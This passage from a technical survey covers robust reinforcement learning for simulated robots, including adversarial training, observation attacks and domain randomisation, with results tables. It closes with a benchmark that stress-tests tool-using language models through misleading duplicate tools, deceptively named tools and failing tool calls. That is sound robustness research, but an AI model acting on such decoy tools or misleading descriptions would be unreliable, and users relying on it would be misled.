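In the probabilistic version (PR-MDP), the adversary sometimes takes full control for a step, which resembles an occasional abrupt push. The noisy version (NR-MDP) resembles a constant interfering force, such as the pull of extra weight. Both are special cases of the worst-case objective. In the PR-MDP, the uncertainty set consists of all mixtures of the nominal dynamics, with weight $1-\alpha$, and the dynamics under some other policy, with weight $\alpha$. The user doesn't have to specify ranges for mass or friction, but the set only includes changes that the motors could produce.

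Tessler and colleagues prove that a PR-MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, whereas an NR-MDP may require a random one. An invented task with a single decision shows the difference. Actions lie between −1 and 1, the reward is the square of the executed action, and $\alpha=0.5$. In the NR-MDP, the adversary can answer any fixed action $a$ with $-a$, which makes the reward 0. If the policy instead picks −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the adversary plays $b$ without seeing which, the expected reward is $(1+b^2)/4$, which is at least 0.25. In the PR-MDP, always choosing 1 guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.5, and randomness adds nothing.

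For the robot tasks, Tessler and colleagues trained both players with DDPG, whose deterministic policies cannot represent the best solution to some NR-MDPs. They tuned the settings on Hopper, testing each policy on masses not used in training. The PR-MDP did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15 and got worse outside that range, while the NR-MDP's results changed erratically with small changes in its settings. With the settings from Hopper, both versions beat plain DDPG on most of the other tasks, even when nothing disturbed the robot. On the inverted pendulum, however, the PR-MDP did worse than DDPG. They suspect that $\alpha=0.1$ already gives the adversary too much power on a task where one bad action can drop the pole.

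A further experiment tested where the benefit comes from by having the policy act alone while collecting experience and using the adversary only when computing the updates. The NR-MDP kept most of its advantage, but the PR-MDP lost it. When the adversary did act during collection, the PR-MDP beat the baseline even without added exploration noise, so the adversary's actions also served as exploration. Some of the apparent robustness to an opponent may therefore come from more varied experience, which would also help explain RARL's higher nominal returns.

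*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) later gave a PR-MDP algorithm whose data requirement grows at the best possible rate. DDPG with neural networks has no such guarantee, and Tessler and colleagues call their own deep-learning version a heuristic.

### Adversaries that corrupt observations

An adversary can also falsify what the policy observes. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let the adversary change each number in the observation by at most $\epsilon$, which ranges from 0.05 to 0.15 depending on the robot. The policy then acts on the false observation $\hat s$ instead of the true state $s$.

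For a fixed policy, finding the worst errors is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary acts in an environment made up of the policy and the physics. Its action is the error, and its reward is $-r$. PPO can train the adversary without access to the policy's internals. The resulting attacks were much stronger than earlier ones. A PPO policy for Ant, a four-legged robot, scored 5,687 without an attack, 268 under the strongest earlier attack and −872 under the learned adversary, which made the robot walk backwards.

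For a fixed adversary, the policy faces a partially observable problem, which is harder than the one it faces in RARL. In a small grid world, for example, the agent knows the best action in every cell, but the adversary can report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one, and so repeatedly sends the agent into a trap. A policy with a memory of just eight internal states avoids nearly all the damage by taking earlier observations into account. A better neural network would not have helped the first agent, because it made no approximation errors.

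The method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), updates the policy and the observation adversary in turn, like RARL. Zhang and colleagues then added two components to the policy. The first is memory, in the form of a recurrent network called an LSTM. The second is a smoothness regulariser, which penalises the policy if a small error in the observation can change its action a lot:

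$$\max_{\hat s\in\mathcal{B}(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{B}(s)$ contains the observations within the budget and $D$ measures how much two action distributions differ. The table gives the return under the strongest of six types of attack, with the return without an attack in brackets. For each entry the researchers trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness.

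| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 636 (3,167) | 1,086 (4,472) | −660 (7,117) | −872 (5,687) |
| PPO, memory | 784 (3,060) | 1,259 (2,785) | −886 (5,609) | −513 (5,696) |
| PPO, regulariser | 1,076 (3,705) | 2,908 (4,487) | 3,028 (3,632) | 2,511 (4,292) |
| ATLA | 976 (2,559) | 2,213 (3,138) | 2,170 (5,417) | 33 (4,894) |
| ATLA, memory | 1,224 (3,487) | 3,219 (3,920) | 2,485 (5,766) | 716 (5,612) |
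| ATLA, memory, regulariser | 1,772 (3,291) | 3,239 (3,842) | 4,806 (6,157) | 3,765 (5,359) |

The full combination has the highest return under attack on all four robots. Memory helps on every robot when training includes an adversary, but does little otherwise. Adding the regulariser then helps a great deal on Ant and HalfCheetah but hardly at all on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah the combination is also less conservative than the regulariser alone, which reduces the nominal return by about half. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the regulariser making the network less sensitive to small errors while the adversary exposes weaknesses in the strategy itself.

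However, the table does not include an agent with memory and the regulariser but no adversary, so it does not show how much the adversary contributes to the best result. On Ant, the regulariser alone reaches 2,511 and the adversary with memory only 716, so the adversary's contribution there could be small.

A policy trained with ATLA can also remain vulnerable to attacks found by other methods. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) introduced a more efficient observation adversary and used it both to attack ATLA's policies and to train new ones. Each policy had an advantage against the type of adversary it had trained with. But the policies trained with the new adversary lost only a little against the old one, while ATLA's lost much more against the new one.

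### Why one adversary is not enough

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give an example of a policy overfitting to its opponent. A robot learns to walk east while an adversary produces wind from the north or the south. If the wind in a given state always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north there. When the wind stops, the robot still leans and may fall over, and a wind from the south makes a fall more likely.

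Making the adversary random does not solve the problem if it draws a new force at every step, as standard policies do. With little randomness, the robot can still predict the wind and lean against it. With a lot of randomness, gusts from the two sides largely cancel out. Either way, the robot does not prepare for a strong wind that lasts the whole episode and could come from either side. Preparing it for such a wind would require an adversary that picks a direction at random before the episode and keeps to it.

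The researchers tested for overfitting by swapping adversaries. They trained each policy against one adversary, with a different random seed for each pair, then tested it for 20 episodes against each adversary from the other runs. The policies did well against their own adversaries and very badly against the others, although all the adversaries had the same budget. Policies trained against three adversaries each held up against those from other runs. Weaker adversaries could also explain this result, as Vinitsky and colleagues point out, so the swap test needs support from tests in changed environments.

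Their method, robustness via adversary populations (RAP), trains one policy against $n$ adversaries:

$$\max_\pi\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\nu_i}\ J(\pi,\nu_i),$$

where $J(\pi,\nu_i)$ is the policy's return against adversary $i$. Before each episode the program picks one adversary at random, and that adversary learns only from the episodes in which it took part. If the policy specialises in resisting one of them, another can gain by pushing in a different direction. No term in the objective forces the adversaries to differ; the researchers rely on their random initial networks and on noise in the updates. Shioya, Iwasawa and Matsuo, in *Extending Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Considering Adaptation and Diversity*, had earlier trained several adversaries against one policy and also reported better results in the test environment than with their baseline.

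### Adversary populations compared with domain randomisation

Vinitsky and colleagues compared RAP with plain PPO, a single adversary and domain randomisation, all with PPO as the base algorithm. The adversaries add their own command to the policy's, as in the NR-MDP. The policy's commands range from −1 to 1 and the adversary's from −0.25 to 0.25. The program limits the two separately because otherwise the policy could cancel the adversary's command by always issuing its own at full strength.

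The validation test varies torso mass and friction together over a grid. On Hopper, both range from 0.7 to 1.3 times their normal values. On HalfCheetah and Ant, mass ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal and friction from 0.1 to 0.9. Domain randomisation drew its training environments from the same ranges, which gave it a considerable advantage. The held-out test uses eight new environments per robot, in which some surfaces have the highest friction in the range and the rest have the lowest. The table shows average returns over ten seeds.

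| Robot and test | PPO | Domain randomisation | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1,182 | 2,662 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| HalfCheetah, validation | 5,659 | 3,864 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 |
| HalfCheetah, held-out | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant, validation | 6,336 | 6,743 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 |
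| Ant, held-out | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

A single adversary made almost no difference on the validation tests and slightly lowered the return on Hopper and HalfCheetah. This conflicts with the results for RARL. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that RARL benefited from its hand-picked points of attack, since a force on a foot may resemble changed friction more closely than an altered motor command does. A population of adversaries clearly helped on Hopper and helped moderately on HalfCheetah. On Ant, the results with one, three and five adversaries are within about 2% of each other, so the evidence for using a population there is weak.

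Domain randomisation has the highest average score on Hopper and Ant in both tests. On Hopper's held-out test, its average is only 38 points higher than that of training with three adversaries, but its scores are more consistent. The policy trained with domain randomisation scores between 1,560 and 1,710 in all eight environments, while the one trained with three adversaries scores between 2,080 and 2,240 in five and only about 600 in the other three. Domain randomisation is therefore the better choice here for a user who cares about the worst case.

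HalfCheetah is the exception: domain randomisation scored 3,864 on the ranges it had trained on, well below the 5,659 of a PPO policy trained without variation. The policy had become much better at low friction and much worse elsewhere. The averaging objective alone cannot explain this, because PPO's policy would have scored higher on that same average. Training must have settled on a policy suited to low friction and failed to find a better one, and Vinitsky and colleagues also partly blame optimisation difficulties. When they changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method on HalfCheetah. The adversarial methods avoid this failure because they do not use a friction range, but they require choosing a budget instead.

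On Hopper, the held-out return rose as the population grew to three adversaries, then generally declined up to eleven, the most that memory allowed. Total experience stayed the same, so each adversary in a larger population had less to learn from. This may explain the decline, though the researchers did not test it separately. They also leave open whether a single adversary would bring the same benefit if it received a random number at the start of each episode, which would let it choose the wind direction in advance.

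### Why training can become unstable

In ordinary reinforcement learning the environment stays the same while the policy improves. In RARL each player's environment includes the other player, so an update that helps one player can make the other's problem unsolvable. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a system simple enough to follow by hand. Its state is a single number $x$, which changes according to

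$$x_{t+1}=2.7\,x_t-0.45\,u_t-0.15\,w_t,$$

where $u_t=-Kx_t$ is the policy's action and $w_t=-Lx_t$ is the adversary's. The two players learn the numbers $K$ and $L$. Each step therefore multiplies $x$ by

$$m=2.7+0.45K+0.15L.$$

The system is stable if $m$ lies between −1 and 1. Otherwise, $x$ does not settle to zero. The policy minimises the sum of $x_t^2+u_t^2-2.07\,w_t^2$ over time, and the adversary maximises it. The last term penalises the adversary for large disturbances.

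Suppose the policy starts at $K=-4.6$. Without a disturbance, $m$ is 0.63, so the system is stable. The adversary then raises $L$ step by step. At $L\approx2.47$, $m$ reaches 1 and the total cost becomes infinite. The penalty on the adversary is too small to stop it before that point. The starting policy must therefore be stable against the adversary's best response, not just without a disturbance.

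Even such a starting point can fail if each player optimises fully before the other gets a turn. With $K=-6.6$ the adversary's best response is finite, at $L\approx-2.56$. The policy then optimises against this fixed adversary and moves towards $K\approx-2.92$, where $m$ again reaches 1. It does so because the adversary pushes harder as $x$ grows, which increases the charge. The charge counts as a gain for the policy, so the policy can lower its cost without limit by letting $x$ grow.

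Zhang, Hu and Başar propose updating the adversary to its best response after every small policy update. They prove that this converges to the optimal solution if the initial policy is stable against the worst disturbance. Simulated robots with capped forces and episodes of limited length cannot accumulate an infinite total penalty, so the example shows how training can fail, but not how often it does in practice.

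Practical experience suggests that weaker adversaries work better. Tessler and colleagues used ten policy updates per adversary update for the PR-MDP, and performance dropped when they gave the adversary more updates than the policy. They suggest that either the policy had fewer updates in total or the quickly trained adversary pushed it towards a poor solution. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) argue that on systems that are hard to stabilise, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable policy. The adversary then gets ahead and can even make the final policy less robust. They add a constraint that keeps the system stable during training.

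### Dividing the cost by the size of the disturbance

In *Taming the Adversary* (2026), Lee and Lee change what the adversary maximises. Their method, cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training (CoDRA), uses costs, which the policy minimises, in place of rewards. If $C$ is the expected total cost and $W$ the expected total of the squared forces, the objective is

$$\min_\pi\ \max_\nu\ \frac{C}{W}.$$

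Lee and Lee take the logarithm of the ratio, which turns it into a difference and leaves each player's best response unchanged. They also ignore the policy's indirect influence on $W$. The gradients, which give the direction of each player's updates, are then

$$\text{policy:}\ \ \frac{\nabla_\pi C}{C},\qquad\qquad \text{adversary:}\ \ \frac{\nabla_\nu C}{C}-\frac{\nabla_\nu W}{W}.$$

The policy's updates point in the same direction as in ordinary adversarial training, and only their size changes. The adversary, however, now gains from a larger force only if the cost grows proportionally faster than the squared force. Suppose doubling the force raises the cost from 10 to 30. An adversary in RARL would double the force, but one in CoDRA would not, because the squared force quadruples while the cost only triples. No penalty weight has to be tuned, although the force still has a hard cap.

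In principle, the ratio also grows when the force shrinks towards zero while some cost remains, which would reward an adversary for applying almost no force. Lee and Lee add 1 to both denominators to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero, and this also weakens the incentive to shrink the force. They state that the ratio is inspired by H-infinity control but carries no formal H-infinity guarantee.

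They tested the method on a single and a double inverted pendulum with 20 seeds and used DDPG for every method. The adversaries in CoDRA and RARL pushed the pole sideways with the same maximum force. The domain randomisation baseline varied the masses in every episode over ranges that covered all the test masses. In testing, they either applied a constant sideways force or changed the masses. The table shows average costs on the single pendulum, where lower is better.

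| Method | Nominal | Constant force of 6 | Worst mass combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| PR-MDP | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| NR-MDP | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

Each technique did best on the shift closest to its training. Domain randomisation had the lowest cost when the masses changed and the highest under a strong force. CoDRA had the second-lowest cost when the masses changed, but it was more conservative than domain randomisation, RARL and plain DDPG. RARL did slightly better than CoDRA under the strong force. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between seeds.

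CoDRA did far better on the double pendulum, where a fall ends the episode with a penalty. Its nominal cost was 0.08, about a thirteenth of the cost with domain randomisation. Under a constant force of 4, it fell in 8% of episodes, while DDPG, domain randomisation, RARL and the two action-robust methods fell in 54% to 100%. At a force of 6, above the adversary's cap of 5, CoDRA fell in 78% of episodes and its advantage nearly disappeared. It also had a lower cost than domain randomisation in eight of nine mass combinations, even though only domain randomisation varied the masses in training. The exception was a light lower link with a heavy upper one, where CoDRA had a higher cost than every method except RARL.

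Lee and Lee also ran the control that the original RARL experiments lacked, a DDPG policy trained under random forces instead of a learned adversary. On the double pendulum, this policy was the strongest alternative to CoDRA in most conditions, ahead of RARL and domain randomisation. Under a constant force of 2, its cost was 2.54 and CoDRA's was 0.62, so the learned adversary clearly helped against forces. Averaged over the mass combinations, the costs were 1.28 and 0.89, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the benefit for changed masses on this task may therefore come from training under any persistent disturbance.

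## Randomising the simulator

Domain randomisation trains the policy in many versions of the simulator, each with randomly drawn properties such as mass and friction. It requires no second learner, but the designer has to decide in advance which properties to vary and by how much. If the ranges are too narrow, the policy is unprepared for conditions outside them, but it may not learn anything if they are too wide.

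*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of randomising the simulator to Jakobi and colleagues, who in 1995 added random noise to simulated sensors and actuators and arguably achieved the first transfer from simulation to a real robot. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes the later steps. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. In 2018, Peng and colleagues randomised mass, friction, damping and latency, and their policy pushed objects with a real robot without further training.

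### The algorithm and its objective

The simulator has a list of adjustable parameters, $\xi$, such as the torso's mass, the floor's friction and the motors' delay. Training goes as follows:

1. Choose which parameters to vary and a distribution $p(\xi)$, often a uniform one over a range for each parameter.
2. At the start of each episode, draw $\xi$ from $p$ and set the simulator accordingly.
3. Run the policy for the episode, usually without giving it $\xi$.
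4. Update the policy with the base algorithm and return to step 2.

Domain randomisation maximises the average return over environments, $\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}[J(\pi,P_\xi)]$, where $P_\xi$ denotes the dynamics with parameters $\xi$. The base algorithm needs no change, because only its training data become more varied.

Muratore and colleagues recommend starting with the few parameters that matter for the task. For example, the length of a pendulum is crucial for balancing it, whereas the mass of an idealised rolling ball has no effect on its motion. They also explain why most designers draw new values once per episode rather than at every step. If the sizes of stacked cubes changed at every step, the cubes would lose contact or overlap, and the simulator would have to keep moving them. Keeping the values constant within an episode also lets a policy with memory infer them.

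The values have to be physically consistent with one another. For example, static friction must be at least as high as dynamic friction. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a standard routine that draws the two independently and lowers the dynamic value where necessary. If both have the same range, this makes them equal in half of all episodes. The paper's own method is to draw dynamic friction first and then draw static friction from the values above it.

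*GzDRL* (2026) gives a small example of the benefit. The task is to balance a pendulum on a flying quadrotor, and the researchers scaled the mass, inertia and motor response times by factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Over 1,000 test episodes with varied dynamics, the policy trained with randomisation scored 643 on average and the one trained without it scored 440. During training, the policy with randomisation had a slightly lower average, 398 against 428. On the bicycle robot, however, randomising the actuator gains did not clearly improve success in the real world, and in simulation the policies performed about equally well with and without randomisation.

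### Errors that the parameters cannot express

Domain randomisation lets the designer use specific knowledge about what is uncertain. For example, Vinitsky and colleagues point out that a designer who finds friction hard to measure can train the policy with a wide range of frictions.

Randomisation is limited to variations that the simulator can represent. Muratore and colleagues stress that a simulator remains an approximation even when all its parameters are accurate, because it omits some physical effects and computes others in discrete steps. If a simulated motor responds instantly but the real one builds up torque gradually, no choice of mass or friction will reproduce that delay exactly. A policy can then do well over the whole training range and still fail on the robot.

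He and Xu give an example from four-legged robots. Tan and colleagues found in 2018 that randomising the dynamics was not enough for their policies to transfer to the real robot. They had to improve the simulated actuators first, and then randomised what remained uncertain. Hwangbo and colleagues later replaced the actuator formula with a neural network trained to imitate the real actuators. Their policies worked on the real robot without further training and enabled it to get up after a fall.

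Cloth is harder still, because its shape takes many variables to describe and its material properties are difficult to measure. In an experiment described by He and Xu, Matas and colleagues randomised both the images and the dynamics. The real robot succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest cloth task, but only 40% on diagonal folding and 47% on hanging. He and Xu conclude that heavier randomisation does the least to close this gap, and that it helps more to change what the robot transfers from simulation, for example by transferring a flinging motion instead of a complete policy.

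### Why the average can sacrifice hard settings

Even when the simulator includes the right variation, a policy trained to maximise average return may not learn to handle it. Suppose a fast gait returns 100 on an ordinary floor and 0 on ice, while a careful gait returns 70 on both. If the policy has to use one gait everywhere, the fast gait has the higher average as long as fewer than 30% of the training floors are icy. With ice in 10% of episodes, its average is 90, although the robot always falls on ice. A policy with memory could switch gaits if it recognised the ice before falling.

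The distribution therefore matters as much as the endpoints of the range. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a range containing the true value is of little use if almost no probability lies near it. This happens easily when many parameters are randomised. If mass and friction vary independently and uniformly, a mass in the top tenth of its range coincides with a friction in the bottom tenth in only 1% of episodes. If the policy could earn a similar return in every setting, failing in all of these episodes would lower its average return by about 1% at most.

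*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) considers optimising average performance unacceptable where safety requires good performance in rare environments and engineers cannot test the policy sufficiently beforehand. One remedy is to optimise CVaR, the average return over the worst-performing fraction of simulators, instead of the average over all of them. Another is to sample difficult settings more often, but the policy then trains less on ordinary ones.

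### Four levels of coverage

In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested how the width of the randomisation ranges affects the base algorithms PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2. TD-MPC2 learns a model of the environment and uses it to plan ahead. They trained policies with each algorithm on 18 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems such as walking, balancing a pole and spinning an object with a finger. For each algorithm, they trained policies without randomisation and with four levels of it.

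The table gives the ranges as multiples of the nominal values. The "nominal-centred" test uses the same ranges as narrow training, and the "shifted" test uses only values outside them.

| Parameter | Narrow | Moderate | Broad | Extensive | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.85–1.15 | 0.8–1.2 | 0.7–1.3 | 0.5–1.8 | 0.7–0.85 or 1.15–1.3 |
| Damping | 0.7–1.5 | 0.6–1.7 | 0.5–2 | 0.3–3 | 0.5–0.7 or 1.5–2 |
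| Actuator strength | 0.85–1.15 | 0.8–1.2 | 0.7–1.3 | 0.5–1.6 | 0.7–0.85 or 1.15–1.3 |
| Friction | 0.7–1.3 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.5–1.5 | 0.3–2 | 0.5–0.7 or 1.3–1.5 |
| Length | 0.95–1.05 | 0.9–1.1 | 0.85–1.15 | 0.8–1.2 | 0.85–0.95 or 1.05–1.15 |

Each test runs 10 episodes in each of 15 fixed environments. The shifted test requires policies with narrow training to extrapolate, but it lies entirely within the ranges used for broad and extensive training. If covering the test conditions during training were what mattered, the broad and extensive policies should have performed best on it, but they did not.

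Wider randomisation ranges did not consistently give better results. On the finger-spinning task, narrow randomisation worked well with all three algorithms, even though every shifted environment lay outside the training range. In the nominal-centred test, narrow randomisation often improved on training without randomisation, but wider ranges could reduce the gain. Randomisation helped SAC substantially on the walking robot's walking and standing tasks, whereas broader ranges lowered the return for several other algorithm-task pairs.

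Hamed and colleagues explain that wider ranges make learning harder and give the policy less experience of any one region. With the ranges in the table, if all five parameters vary independently, about 3% of broad draws fall within the shifted ranges on every parameter, compared with only 0.2% of extensive draws. The extensive policy therefore trains in such an environment about once in 500 episodes, even though its range covers the test conditions.

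No algorithm had a consistent advantage under randomisation, so the study provides no evidence that SAC's entropy term reliably makes randomisation more effective. The comparison can't rule out such a benefit, though, because the algorithms differ in many other ways. PPO often produced a good policy in less time, but it ran 2,048 environments in parallel while the others used their standard setups.

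Hamed and colleagues trained and tested their policies in the same simulator, so the results do not cover errors outside its parameters. They also report only the best training run for each setting, which can hide how often randomisation makes training fail.

### Widening the ranges during training

One way to avoid both narrow and unmanageable ranges is to start narrow and widen them as the policy improves. OpenAI used this approach, automatic domain randomisation, to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, turn it into an explicit optimisation problem. Their method, DORAEMON, looks for the most varied distribution of simulators on which the policy still succeeds often enough:

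$$\max_{\pi,\nu}\ \mathcal{H}(\nu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(\text{success}\mid\pi,\nu)\ge q.$$

Here $\nu$ is the distribution of simulator parameters, $\mathcal{H}(\nu)=-\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}[\log\nu(\xi)]$ is its entropy, and $q$ is the required success rate. The designer defines success, for example as pushing a box to within 3 cm of its target.

The entropy $\mathcal{H}(\nu)$ measures how much the simulators differ, while policy entropy measures how random the robot's actions are. If $\nu$ is uniform over a range of width $w$, then $\mathcal{H}(\nu) = \log w$, so doubling the range of frictions adds $\log 2$, about 0.69, whatever the policy does. The two entropies can vary independently, so even a deterministic policy can train on a high-entropy distribution of simulators.

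DORAEMON alternates between two updates. It runs the policy in simulators drawn from the current distribution and updates the policy with SAC. It then uses the same episodes to choose the next distribution, without running extra tests. To estimate the success rate under a candidate distribution $\nu'$, it weights each successful episode by how much more often $\nu'$ would draw its parameters:

$$\widehat{\Pr}(\text{success})=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\nu'(\xi_k)}{\nu(\xi_k)}\,\sigma_k,$$

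where $\sigma_k$ is 1 if episode $k$ succeeded and 0 otherwise. Among distributions close to the current one, it picks the one with the highest entropy that meets the required success rate. Because the estimate can be too optimistic, the method also needs a way back. If success falls below $q$, it first moves to the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success rate.

A cart that has to hold its position on a slope illustrates the result. If its motor's maximum force is half the cart's weight, it can succeed on slopes of up to 30° in either direction. With a uniform distribution and $q=0.5$, the range could widen to 60°, since half of the slopes would still be manageable. In Tiboni and colleagues' experiment, the policies learned to handle all feasible slopes at every value of $q$ tested, but lower values led to more training on impossible slopes.

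They also tested the method on six standard simulated tasks with ten seeds each. On HalfCheetah, the masses and friction ranged from about 5% to 195% of their nominal values. DORAEMON always did better than training on the full uniform range from the start, even when its own distribution eventually became uniform. The order of training therefore seems to matter, not just the final range. This fits HalfCheetah's failure under fixed randomisation in Vinitsky and colleagues' experiment. Training still became unstable on Walker2d and Swimmer, where performance declined as harder simulators entered the distribution, so they kept the best policy from each training run.

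A real robot arm had to push a box with an unknown centre of mass. The researchers randomised 17 parameters, including 14 for the damping and friction of the arm's joints. The table compares DORAEMON with training in one simulator, training on the full range, automatic domain randomisation, and LSDR, an earlier method that adapts the distribution towards a given target range.

| Method | Success, simulation | Success, real robot | Distance from target, real robot |
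|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 15% | 13% | 8.1 cm |
| Full range from the start | 0.02% | 0% | 23.3 cm |
| Automatic domain randomisation | 30% | 27% | 4.2 cm |
| LSDR | 38% | 47% | 7.4 cm |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% | 2.7 cm |

Training on the full range was worse than no randomisation, and none of the ten policies learned anything useful. The comparison between DORAEMON and LSDR on the real robot is less certain because each had only 30 attempts, of which DORAEMON succeeded in 18 (60%) and LSDR in 14 (47%).

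Every method in these experiments used SAC, and every policy received its five most recent states and actions. DORAEMON's advantage therefore comes from how it chooses the distribution, not from policy entropy or memory. No experiment removes SAC's entropy term to measure its contribution.

DORAEMON also doesn't protect against the worst case. The main experiments required a success rate of $q=0.5$, so the policy could fail in half of the simulators drawn, and these failures may all lie in one difficult region. Raising $q$ did not solve this on Hopper, because the distribution of simulators then stayed narrower and the policy generalised less well. When the researchers lowered the return that counted as success, DORAEMON produced more varied simulators, but the policy's returns were lower.

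The method draws each parameter independently and starts at the centre of the ranges, which causes problems if the centre is infeasible or if only certain combinations work. Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025) address this in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* with GoFlow, which represents the distribution with a neural network. The distribution can then concentrate on several separate regions and, for instance, pair heavy objects with high friction if they are manageable only then. GoFlow maximises the average return plus an entropy bonus, minus a penalty for abrupt changes in the distribution. In simulated tests, it succeeded on a larger share of the full range than the earlier methods, and they also used it to train a real arm to insert gears.

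Automatic methods may mainly save the work of choosing ranges by hand. In *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), DORAEMON performed about as well as hand-tuned uniform ranges.

### Fitting the distribution to real data

Measurements from the real robot can narrow the randomisation ranges before training starts. For tasks that require speed or precision, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important dynamics as accurately as practical, then randomising within the remaining uncertainty.

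Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a version that uses a fixed dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of real transitions. Each transition records a state, an action and the next state. The method chooses the distribution of simulator parameters $p_\phi$ that makes the recorded transitions most likely:

$$\hat\phi=\arg\max_\phi\sum_{(s,a,s')\in\mathcal{D}}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\left[P_\xi(s'\mid s,a)\right].$$

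In their analysis, $p_\phi$ is a normal distribution, so fitting it gives a mean and a spread for the simulator parameters. The policy then trains on simulators with parameters drawn from this distribution.

They prove that, as the dataset grows, the mean converges to the true parameters and the spread shrinks to zero. The convergence is in probability, so large errors become increasingly unlikely, and under an additional smoothness condition the estimate converges with probability one. For comparison, they tighten an existing bound on the return lost in the real environment under uniform randomisation over $M$ clearly distinguishable simulators. The bound grows as $M^3\log(MH)$, where $H$ is the episode length, so it becomes weak when $M$ is large.

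The result requires that one setting of the simulator matches reality and that the data can identify it. Data from a robot that never slips, for example, may contain no information about the floor's maximum grip. With such data, the estimate converges to a set of distributions that all fit the recorded transitions equally well. If no setting matches reality, the estimate converges to the best fit, which may not produce a good policy.

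The theorems concern the accuracy of the fitted distribution, not the return of the resulting policy. The distribution's spread also doesn't measure how uncertain the estimate is. If a single simulator explains a small dataset best, the fitted distribution has no spread, even though a different simulator might fit better with more data. Extra randomisation could still be useful in that case.

In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) base the spread on statistical uncertainty instead. They study systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. From $N$ experiments, they estimate the parameters and construct a region that contains the true ones with high probability. Domain randomisation minimises the average cost over this region. They compare it with designing the controller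 as if the estimate were exact, and with robust control, which minimises the largest excess cost over the best controller for each system in the region.

With enough data, the excess cost of domain randomisation has a bound of the form

$$\frac{c}{N}\,\operatorname{tr}(HF^{-1})+2\operatorname{tr}(VH),$$

plus terms that vanish faster. $F$ measures how informative each experiment is, $H$ how sensitive the cost is to errors in the parameters, $V$ the spread of the randomisation, and $c$ depends on the required confidence. The second term is the price of randomising. It remains if the ranges are fixed at, say, plus or minus 30%, but falls in proportion to $1/N$ if the region shrinks as data accumulate. Domain randomisation then reaches the best possible rate, up to a constant factor, as does trusting the estimate.

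The bound for robust control also falls as $1/N$, but can be much larger. Suppose that errors in ten parameters contribute separately to the excess cost, with one contributing 1 unit and the other nine 0.1 units each. The bound for domain randomisation depends on the sum of these contributions, 1.9, and the bound for robust control depends on ten times the largest, 10. Fujinami and colleagues have not proved that this difference is unavoidable, but their simulations support it. With little data, robust control does better because it can stabilise the system despite a rough estimate, and the simulations suggest that domain randomisation falls between the two alternatives.

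Averaging is safer in this setting than in most robot training. An unstable system has an infinite long-run cost, so a controller that fails to stabilise even a small share of the simulated systems has an infinite average cost. In an episode of limited length, a fall lowers the return by only a limited amount, and higher returns on other simulated systems can make up for it.

### Randomising the environment of a language model

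Domain randomisation can also change text and software instead of physics. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, apply it to language models that use tools, such as programs that search a database or send a request to a website. Their benchmark starts with 199 tasks and has 22 types of perturbation, each based on a documented failure. It groups them into four categories:

- Observation perturbations add typing errors or reword the request and the tool descriptions.
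- Action perturbations add a misleading alternative, such as a second tool with the same name.
- Reward perturbations change the information for choosing between tools, for example by giving a costlier tool a name that suggests efficiency.
- Transition perturbations make the first tool call fail, for example with a timeout, and then test whether the model recovers.

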